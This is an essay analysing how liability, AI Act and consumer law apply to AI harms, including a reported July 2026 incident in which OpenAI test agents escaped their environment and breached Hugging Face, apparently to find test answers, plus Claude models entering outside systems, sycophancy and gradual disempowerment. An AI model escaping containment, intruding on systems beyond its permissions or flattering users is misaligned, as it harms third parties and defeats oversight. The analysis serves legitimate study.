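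The same arithmetic applies to the extortionist. The assistant's provider could argue that he would have succeeded without it. But if agents make attacks quicker and easier, criminals can also target people they used to ignore. A retired man's photographs are not worth a week of a skilled hacker's time, but they may be worth ten minutes of an agent's. If AI had tripled the number of attacks on people like him, two in three victims would have escaped without it, so the formula gives a 67% probability that he would have been one of them. A court would still have to accept a statistic as proof about one man. The provider could add that the victim had ignored security updates for years, and a court might reduce his compensation for that.

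### Models that anyone can download

The retired man's case becomes much harder if the extortionist downloaded an open-weight model and ran it himself. The developer can't close an account or add a filter, and the extortionist can train the safeguards out of his copy. The developer also has no record of what he did, so his victim may never learn which model he used or what it contributed.

Because the developer loses control of the model after release, the dispute in court shifts to whether the model was safe on the day of release. The developer can argue that it was, and that it became dangerous only when someone removed its safeguards. The man can reply that safeguards anyone can remove were inadequate from the start, which is a good argument if researchers had already shown how easy removal was. But he can't fault the developer for failing to update the model, because the developer has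 no way to impose an update. He can propose only alternative designs that the developer could have adopted before release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data or keeping the weights private.

Keeping the weights private would also hinder defenders. Hugging Face could continue its investigation with an open-weight model after the filters on other models blocked its staff.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

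AI agents that OpenAI was testing, not criminals, broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that early that month OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of several models, with reduced safeguards, in a test environment that had only one indirect link to the internet. On 9 July the models found a way out through that link, and two days later they entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says they were looking for answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

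Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. The agents had gained access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI later published a technical report on the breach. The company had missed several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

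OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own security tests. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. It blamed a configuration error that had left some test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no internet access. Two of the three had not noticed the intrusion.

The new Product Liability Directive could not cover these events, since it does not apply to products placed on the market or put into service before December 2026. But the six questions show how a similar breach would fare under it:

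1. Is there a product on the market? Probably not. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test and had not supplied them to anyone. Hugging Face could argue that a company puts software into service when it first uses it commercially, but an internal test is a poor fit for that rule.
2. Is the loss of a recognised kind? Hardly any of it is. Hugging Face's staff had to spend time on the intrusion, and the agents saw data they should not have seen. The directive covers neither pure economic loss nor disclosure. Even if the agents had destroyed the company's internal datasets, those were professional data.
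3. Is there a defect? This is debatable. People can expect software not to break into a stranger's computers, but OpenAI had reduced the safeguards deliberately in order to measure what the models could do. The fault lay at least as much in the test environment.
4. Did the defect cause the loss? This is much easier to answer than in a case of misuse. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events, OpenAI has acknowledged that its models were responsible, and no criminal made an independent decision along the way.
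5. Is there a person who can claim? No, because Hugging Face is a company.
6. Would a changed design remove the harm without removing the function? Yes. OpenAI could have run the same test in an environment with no route to the internet.

The breach was traceable and avoidable, so it meets the two conditions that cause the most trouble in cases of misuse. A product-defect claim still fails, mainly because the directive protects private individuals from products that companies supply, and here one company's experiment harmed another company.

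An agent already on sale could do similar damage to a private person. Suppose a woman asks her agent to sort out her insurance, and it breaks into a neighbour's computer to look for a document, deleting his holiday pictures in the process. The neighbour can claim compensation even though he never bought or used the agent. People are surely entitled to expect that an agent running an errand won't do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and the provider could have made the agent ask permission before entering an unfamiliar system. Product liability suits this case well if the neighbour can find out whose agent it was.

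### Legal action over the breach

Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI. When CNN asked its chief executive, Clement Delangue, on 31 July about legal action, he answered "We don't want to" (Novak, 2026, *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*). He said a company of about 200 people didn't necessarily have the legal resources or the will to sue. He had asked OpenAI to commit $100 million in computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences.

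Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 September. It alleges that about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). LASST relies on California's laws on unfair competition and computer access and does not allege a product defect (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It wants an injunction to prevent further intrusions. OpenAI considers the suit meritless (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

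A California law bars the defence that an AI acted on its own, but LASST still has to prove its claim that people at OpenAI caused the access knowingly or in wilful blindness.

Hugging Face might have a claim under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets some victims of hacking sue. Cohen and colleagues think that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards disabled and a link to outside networks could amount to recklessness under one of the Act's provisions. However, that provision covers someone who *intentionally* gains access and then recklessly causes damage, and no human at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. Cohen and colleagues cite a 1991 ruling that upheld a conviction over a self-replicating program, but its author had released it onto a network on purpose. The Act also excludes civil claims for negligent software design. In the UK, the law firm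 Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which was written long before anyone could recklessly release a system that hacks by itself.

A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that negligence may fit the break-in better than product liability, because OpenAI chose to disable safeguards in an environment it had not adequately contained. The warning signs that OpenAI missed would support a negligence claim, and Hugging Face wouldn't have to show that the agents were a product or that anyone had sold them. Hugging Face might still recover little, because American courts often refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial losses, which may include the time its staff spent on the break-in.

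## Gradual loss of personal autonomy

Product liability is hard to apply to a gradual loss of autonomy because every claim begins with an injury. Someone who slowly loses the ability to manage without an assistant may never notice the change and can't point to a day when it happened. A break-in, by contrast, happens on a particular day and leaves records.

People can lose autonomy in at least four ways. They may lose a skill because they stop practising it, or become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Their beliefs may shift because a chatbot flatters or persuades them. They may also hand over so many decisions that it becomes hard to take them back. One person can experience all four at once. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

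### Losing a skill

An assistant that gives finished answers removes the practice that maintains a skill, while one that gives hints or asks the user to try first removes less of it. Researchers have to test people without the assistant to measure the loss of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people scored higher on logic puzzles while using AI than they did alone afterwards.

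*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the second, 585 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI and set three more problems. People in the AI group solved 71% of these, compared with 77% in the control group. Those who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so these two groups may have differed in other ways. The session lasted only about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget how to solve fraction problems, so the trial is better evidence of missed practice and reduced patience than of a lost skill.

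Longer trials at universities have found opposite effects. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly chose which of 30 instructors would add an AI tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

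The education professor Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts that the tutor was responsible, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used it. If a similar share of students accounted for the whole drop of 0.37 standard deviations, they must have lost about 2.5 standard deviations on average (0.37/0.15). A loss that large would put an average student behind 99% of the class, so something else probably explains much of the drop.

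*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports gains instead. The trial covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied science and mathematics, and let instructors design AI tools for their own classes. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they got an answer. At Maryland, only two instructors had the tutor set to guide students this way at the end of the term. This difference in design may explain the different results, but Li and colleagues could not tell which of their instructors' ideas had worked.

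Results from smaller trials are also mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which people with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), access to AI raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, but students who had used it to generate text lost their gains once it was removed. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm to performance shortly after the AI was removed.

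The best-known evidence on whether experienced professionals lose skill comes from task-specific AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced a program to flag possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the program was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. But the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). A study of 13 doctors in Norway, which covered 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used such a program, found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

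None of the trials of general-purpose AI followed the same person for longer than an academic term. The closest evidence on what years of delegation might do comes from older software. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

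### Emotional dependence

A companion chatbot is available at any hour and requires nothing in return. A lonely person may turn to it often, see friends less and become lonelier, which makes the chatbot more attractive. Human mannerisms, a memory for personal details and pleas for the user to stay could all encourage this. Researchers look for signs such as loneliness, less time with other people and distress when the service is unavailable.

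Bengio and colleagues report that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of emotional dependence. It is harder to say whether chatbots cause this dependence, because lonely people may seek them out. In a four-week trial that *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarises, the heaviest users of a chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so this is a correlation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up about a year later. Using the app for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. This is also a correlation, and only 439 of the users took part in the follow-up.

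Randomised trials have found smaller effects or none. One trial assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for three weeks or to play word games. The chats had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company, but some reported that they now took their questions to friends and colleagues. Two weeks after the trial ended, the two-week group felt more competent and autonomous than the one-day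 group. These effects are small, the study found none on mood, and the participants knew how long they had gone without AI, which may have affected their answers. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that everyday use of an assistant affects how autonomous people feel.

### Changes of belief

An assistant that agrees with its user too readily is called sycophantic. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward flattery because people like to hear that they are right. The effect on a user may build up as they bring every quarrel to the same agreeable assistant. Researchers can measure this effect by assigning people to models that behave differently and comparing their views afterwards.

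*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 Americans who discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. Users of the flattering AI became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral AI, though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. If providers let customers choose, many will therefore choose the flattering version.

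AI advice may do more good than harm on questions with a correct answer. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the model flattered its users, but talking to it made their choices more accurate on average. The researchers caution that this may not hold for politics and other matters of identity.

Warnings, the usual remedy for a danger that a manufacturer can't remove, may not work here. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which users seldom noticed flattery. According to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed what people thought of a flattering AI without making them less susceptible to its advice.

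### Handing over decisions

Someone may begin by asking an assistant for options, later ask for a recommendation, and end up asking for the exact words to send. Ready-made scripts encourage this, as do agents that act unless the user objects. Going back becomes harder as the assistant accumulates years of personal information that the user has never organised and can't easily move elsewhere. Good measures would be how often someone overrules the assistant and how well they cope without it for two weeks.

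In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for such patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't match her values. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment.

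Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. Severe outsourcing of personal decisions was rarer still. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment. Some users asked Claude for word-for-word romantic messages, and when to send them, across 50 to 100 exchanges. In roughly 50 cases, users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and said things such as "it wasn't me".

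In separate data on user feedback, users rated conversations with disempowering potential more favorably than average. Ratings were lower where there were signs, often expressions of regret, that users had acted against their own values. A provider that relies on ratings might therefore miss the problem until some users return to complain.

The study has limits. It covers one company's users, a Claude model did the classification, and two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. It also examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow anyone over the months in which a habit of delegation would develop.

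### A contented user

Suppose a 45-year-old translator starts using an assistant to plan his meals. Two years later it manages his money, answers his messages and tells him which invitations to accept. It also wrote the message that ended his relationship. He approves most of its suggestions within seconds. His sister thinks he can no longer decide anything alone, but he says he has never been happier. The six questions give this result under the EU's Product Liability Directive, if the assistant went on sale after 8 December 2026:

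1. Is there a product on the market? Yes. He chose the assistant and uses it himself, although the more it does unprompted, the less he resembles the driver of a car.
2. Is the loss of a recognised kind? No. He has no illness for a doctor to certify, and harm from manipulation mostly falls outside the directive.
3. Is there a defect? Probably not. Each suggestion was sensible, and no moment of failure exists for a court to examine. His lawyer could argue that the public may expect an assistant not to make people helpless, but there is no accepted level of helplessness to compare him with.
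4. Did the defect cause the loss? He could hardly prove it. Suppose heavy use raised the share of people who become unable to decide for themselves from 10% to 13%. The chance that the assistant made the difference in his case would be 3 in 13, or about 23%.
5. Is there a person who can claim? In principle he could, but he doesn't want to. His sister has suffered no damage of her own.
6. Would a changed design remove the harm without removing the function? Only in part. The assistant could ask what he thinks before it answers, or offer two options instead of one. But he uses it precisely so that he doesn't have to decide, and he would probably switch off such features or change provider.

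The translator's case clearly passes only the first question. The sixth is especially awkward because the feature his sister objects to is the service he pays for.

### Whether his consent settles the matter

The provider's best argument is that the translator agreed to everything. If he approved 20 suggestions a day, he consented about 14,600 times in two years.

However, he never consented to the overall result. Nobody asked him at the start whether he wanted to become unable to answer an invitation without help, and when he gave his later approvals, he was already less used to deciding. His contentment is also weaker evidence than it seems. If users seldom notice flattery and approve of conversations that may mislead them, some will be content because of that influence.

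This reply can apply too broadly. People also drift into marriages, religions and careers through many small choices, and those commitments change what they want. If a person's satisfaction counted for nothing whenever something had influenced it, no adult could show that he had chosen his own life. A fairer test is whether he knows roughly what he has given up and can get it back. The translator's consent would deserve respect if he went without the assistant for two weeks, coped, and then chose to resume, but his 14,600 approvals would count for much less if he couldn't get through the first morning.

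### Laws that need no defect

Claims over addictive design can succeed, as K.G.M.'s did against Meta and YouTube. But that case involved a child and a recognised illness, so it would not help a healthy adult much.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited some forms of manipulation by any AI system, whether or not it is high-risk. One ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Another covers systems that materially distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply even if the system has this effect without having it as an objective. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to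 €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Both bans also require that the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's recitals mention harm that accumulates over time, which fits gradual processes better than the directive's list of injuries does. A companion chatbot that invented emergencies to stop a disabled user from seeing her family could well break the rules. The translator's assistant probably doesn't, because it answers his questions honestly and being busy or indecisive is not a listed vulnerability. Flattery is a harder case, because a model can learn to flatter from user ratings without anyone at the company intending it, and a court would have to decide whether that is a "purposefully manipulative" technique.

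Consumer law has a lower threshold because it can apply without a defect or an injury. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Consumers harmed by such practices can seek remedies such as compensation or an end to the contract. The European Commission's guidance treats continuing to use a service as one of the decisions the directive protects. If the translator tried to cancel and the assistant told him that he would fall apart without it, he might have a good case. But the directive concerns his dealings as a customer, so it would not cover the invitations he declined or the relationship he ended.

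In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices only if they cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. This test is hard to meet when the user is a satisfied adult who can close the app at any time.

### The case for leaving people alone

Many people think the law should not intervene here at all, because people have always relied on tools and on each other, and giving up a skill is often sensible. Sharma and colleagues themselves say that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered, and they don't regard deference as a problem in itself. A person with a memory disorder who lets an assistant run her day may have more control over her life than before.

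Fears about lost skills can also turn out to be wrong. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they don't need to, because the technology can now handle many of those complications. A regulator who had required them to keep practising open surgery would have wasted their time.

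Legal intervention could also reduce the translator's autonomy, the same harm attributed to the assistant. To protect him from his own choices, an official or a judge would have to decide how much of his life he ought to manage himself.

This is a convincing argument against policing an informed adult's reliance on an assistant, particularly while there is so little evidence of lasting harm. It is much less convincing for a 13-year-old, who has not yet learned the skills she would be giving up. Nor does it justify features that make leaving difficult, such as a companion app that shows pleading messages to users who try to cancel, or an assistant with no way to export two years of their own records. A rule against such features would still let the translator delegate as much as he likes and stop when he wants.

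## Harms spread thinly across society

Diffuse harm has no single identifiable victim, because it either affects millions of people slightly or damages something they all share.

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes three types of harm, using the example of a facial recognition system biased against people of colour. Individual harm happens to one identifiable person, such as a man the system wrongly singles out. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone holds, including people the system never scans. In this example, it is the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

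Collective and societal harm pose different problems for product liability. A court could compensate the victims of collective harm if it could identify them, but societal harm may have no victim who can claim under the Product Liability Directive.

Smuha also gives three reasons why individuals seldom challenge such harms. They may not know about the harm or be able to prove its cause, because the system is opaque. Each person's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. They may have agreed to the practice because they benefit from it, even though it also harms other people.

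Smuha wrote more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and most of the individual uses in her examples are objectionable in themselves, such as a biased match or a manipulative advertisement. General-purpose AI can also cause diffuse harm when every individual use is acceptable.

### How acceptable answers add up

Suppose ten million voters ask an assistant about an election, and its answers very slightly favour one candidate. An evaluator would pass each answer, because the facts are right and both candidates get a fair hearing. If the answers persuade two in every thousand of these voters to switch to that candidate, 20,000 votes change sides and the margin moves by 40,000, which could decide a close race. Conversations with friends might contain far more bias, but it partly cancels out because friends favour different candidates, while the assistant's answers all favour the same one.

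Good answers can also lose their value when everyone gets them. The first applicant who uses an assistant to write her cover letter has an advantage. Once all 200 applicants do it, every letter is excellent and the employer learns little from any of them. If the employer then relies on personal recommendations, applicants without contacts are worse off than when everyone wrote their own mediocre letters.

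Other harms come from sheer quantity. Luminate's *The Data Delusion* compares harms from data use to carbon emissions, where each person suffers much more from other people's emissions than from their own. Scientific publishing now has a problem of this kind.

### Too many papers

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before peer review. Volunteer moderators check each submission. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an announcement from arXiv, reports that monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The previous doubling took about eight years. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

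AI tools have sped up parts of research and made papers much easier to write. In a statement quoted by Gault (2026), arXiv reports an increase in "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several articles, and dense AI-written papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

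Such delays can occur even when submissions only slightly exceed what moderators can check. In September authors submitted about 1,345 papers a day. If moderators could check 1,300 a day, the queue would grow by 45 papers daily, and after six months about 8,100 papers would be waiting, or about six days' work. Yet removing one paper from the queue would shorten the wait by only about a minute.

A mathematician who wrote her own paper and waited two weeks for it to appear has lost time, but no single other paper caused the delay. She would also have no product liability claim against an AI provider, because the directive doesn't cover delays and the assistants that helped write the other papers did what their users asked. Many of those papers may be dull but correct.

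arXiv has one rule that does look for something like a defect. Authors risk a year's suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist, CERN Courier (2026) reports. A moderator can point to a false reference, but that rule does nothing about accurate papers that hardly anyone needs. Since 1 October 2026, therefore, arXiv has also limited every submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time, however good the papers are.

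Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap limits how many papers each person can submit but not how many people can submit, and about 21,000 people with two papers each would reach that total.

Avasthi (2026), who had Claude organise a list of grievances into a blog post, objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare. A researcher with AI tools may now get from a question to a result in days, and some of the additional papers may be real science. The criticism is fair, because the cap treats a prolific good scientist like a spammer. It also shows why a court would find the problem hard to deal with, since a judge would have to weigh the new discoveries against the delays before deciding whether there had been any harm. arXiv can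 simply try a limit, which Boboris calls a stopgap, and change it later.

### Lost jobs

Bengio and colleagues class labour market effects among the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, but it is difficult to say how many jobs AI has eliminated, even if, for example, a country's call centres employ 5% fewer people than they did before AI chatbots became common.

If employment fell after chatbots came into use, the timing would not prove that chatbots were the cause. Employers may have replaced some workers with software and moved other jobs abroad, and total employment alone doesn't show how many jobs were lost to each. Chatbots could also have eliminated jobs even if employment rose, since it might have risen faster without them.

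Better evidence would not help a dismissed call-centre worker much in a product liability case. Even if her employer admitted that it replaced her with a chatbot, she would struggle to call the chatbot defective when she lost her job because it worked well. Her loss is also purely financial, and product liability law generally does not cover such losses. If she soon finds a shop job with slightly lower pay, the loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

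### Proof for the group but not for the person

Claimants would be in a much better position if a defect in an assistant caused clinical depression, a recognised injury, in some users, and researchers had measured the effect perfectly.

Suppose a million people use the assistant. Without the defect, 1% of them, or 10,000, would become depressed during the year. With it, 12,000 do. The relative risk (*RR*), which is the second rate divided by the first, is 1.2. The defect caused 2,000 of the 12,000 cases, but nobody can tell which ones.

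For any number of users *N* and any base rate *p*, there are *N* × *p* × *RR* cases with the defect and *N* × *p* without it. The difference, *N* × *p* × (*RR* − 1), is the number of extra cases. Dividing the extra cases by all cases gives the probability that the defect caused any particular one:

(*RR* − 1) / *RR*

This is the formula used earlier for a criminal who succeeds with a model's help. *N* and *p* cancel out, so the probability is the same whether the assistant has a million users or a billion. When *RR* is 1.2, the probability is 0.2/1.2, or 16.7%. If a court requires each claimant to show that the assistant more likely than not caused their illness, all 12,000 lose, and the provider pays nothing for the 2,000 illnesses it caused. The claimants could win on these statistics only if *RR* were above 2.

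*Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter written for American judges, explains that epidemiology can show that something causes disease and how many extra cases it produces in a group. A claimant has to show that it caused her own disease. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* lists American decisions on the relative-risk threshold of 2. In one of them, *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), a federal court excluded an expert's testimony on causation and noted that epidemiological evidence is sufficient only if it shows a relative risk above 2.

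A claimant can sometimes show a higher probability of causation than the average. If the defect adds 0.2 percentage points to everyone's risk, a woman whose risk would otherwise have been 0.1% now has a risk of 0.3%. Her personal *RR* is 3, and the probability of causation is 67%. Chat records might also help her if they show that the assistant encouraged her despair. But lonely or previously ill users, who may suffer most, have a higher base risk, which lowers their probability of causation.

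The formula also assumes that the defect adds new cases rather than bringing forward ones that would have happened anyway. If it brought everybody's depression forward by up to ten weeks, about 12,000 people instead of 10,000 would fall ill in the first year. *RR* would again be 1.2, but the defect would have affected all 12,000. The legal blog post *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) doubts that this is a serious objection to the threshold, because researchers can calculate the relative risk separately for different periods after exposure. They would need good records of when each person started using the assistant and fell ill.

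EU law makes causation easier to prove in difficult cases, but it probably wouldn't help this claimant. Even if she faces excessive difficulty proving causation, she still has to show that the causal link is likely, and a 16.7% probability is too low. If she relies instead on the presumption for damage that typically follows from a defect, the provider can try to rebut it with the same statistics.

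### Nobody left to compare

Real researchers would not know that *RR* was 1.2 and would have to estimate it by comparing users with non-users. That comparison could mislead them, because lonely people may both use chatbots more and become depressed more often. *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)* notes that small relative risks raise suspicion of this kind of error. Smokers' risk of lung cancer is more than ten times higher than non-smokers', and a link that strong is much harder to attribute to such an error.

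Comparing users with non-users gets harder as AI spreads. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026, more than half the population used AI in some countries. Once nearly everyone uses it, the few who don't will probably differ from users in many other ways. Researchers can still compare heavy users with light ones, or pay people to stop for a while, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users, but a trial of a few weeks can't recreate a society without AI.

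Diffuse harm also reaches people who never use the product, like the mathematician who waited for a moderator. Suppose AI raises the risk of some harm from 1% to 1.2% among users and from 1% to 1.15% among everyone else. A researcher who compares the two groups will find an *RR* of about 1.04, which implies a probability of only 4% that AI caused a given user's harm. The correct figure is still 16.7%. The study would understate the harm because AI raised the risk in the comparison group too.

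More than one developer is usually involved as well. Suppose strangers flood a town's online forum with AI-written abuse, and the *RR* for illness among its residents is 3. The probability that AI caused a given resident's illness is then 67%. But if three equally popular models could have written the abuse and she can't find out which did, the probability that a particular developer's model caused her illness is only 22%, so she loses against all three.

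### Paying for a share of the harm

Courts could replace the all-or-nothing rule with proportional liability, under which a provider pays each claimant her loss multiplied by the probability that the provider caused it. If each of the 12,000 depressed users has lost €30,000, each receives €5,000 and the provider pays €60 million in total. That equals the full loss of the 2,000 people whose illness the provider caused.

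This gives the provider the right incentive to repair the defect. The more-likely-than-not rule doesn't, and it can also make the provider pay too much. At an *RR* of 2.1, the provider would have to pay for all 21,000 cases although it had caused only 11,000.

Proportional liability works less well as compensation. The 2,000 real victims receive a sixth of what they lost, while 10,000 others receive €5,000 for an illness they would have had anyway. Proving the relative risk could also cost far more than €5,000, so the claimants would need to sue together.

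Market-share liability addresses cases in which a plaintiff cannot tell which of several developers caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman alleged that she had developed cancer because her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

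The rule made sense for DES because the companies used the same formula, so a company's share of sales was a reasonable estimate of its share of the harm. AI models are similar but not identical, so a developer with 20% of the market and an unusually careful model would pay for harm its rivals had caused. The rule would often be unnecessary because users know which assistant they used. It would be most useful when other people's use causes the harm, as in the forum.

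Under *Sindell*, the claimant also had to prove that the drug had caused her cancer. A court could combine the two rules, so that a developer with 30% of the market and an *RR* of 1.2 would pay 5% of each claimant's loss (30% of 16.7%). But both rules deal only with causation. The mathematician and the call-centre worker would still recover nothing, because they can't show a defect or a recognised loss.

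A fund could pay people without deciding whose illness the defect had caused. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) examines such arrangements for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents. Tran warns, however, that slow, diffuse risks such as environmental damage have exceeded what insurance markets can absorb. Taxpayers may also be less willing to support a fund for AI than one for vaccines, which benefit the public more clearly.

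### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a much larger diffuse harm is possible, in which humanity permanently loses its influence over economies, cultures and governments even though no AI system seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues start with two reasons institutions serve people. The first is that people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this dependence because they have never lived without it.

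If AI can do most of the work, institutions need people less, and people's deliberate control over institutions also weakens. A strike achieves little if the employer can run the factory without the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to answer to their citizens. Today, a government that neglects its schools will eventually collect less tax from a less productive workforce. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it could neglect its schools and lose little revenue.

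Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing those companies to pay everyone an income, may only move the problem, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies and countries that insisted on keeping people in charge might also lose out to those that didn't. People could stay rich but lose their influence. In the worst case, they could be unable to afford land and energy because AI systems put both to more profitable use.

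These harms can occur without a defective product. Kulveit and colleagues say that the drift can happen even while each AI system follows its own instructions. Suppose a tax office replaces its clerks with agents that make fewer mistakes, a broadcaster has its scripts written more cheaply, and an army buys drones that never refuse an order. A court that examined each purchase separately would find that the buyer was satisfied. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly finds no single agent or defining event behind a gradual loss of control. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

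The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. People would lose their wages, but some would still own capital and could live well on the income. This is a good reply for people with capital, but the post accepts that they would be a small fraction of humanity. Even they would be more exposed than they are today, because they could no longer go back to work if they lost their savings.

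The same post gives the most weight to a version in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned, meaning that they don't seek power but don't quite do what people want. Product law could apply in that version, because people could reasonably call an AI adviser defective if it subtly ignored the wishes of the officials who used it and somebody noticed.

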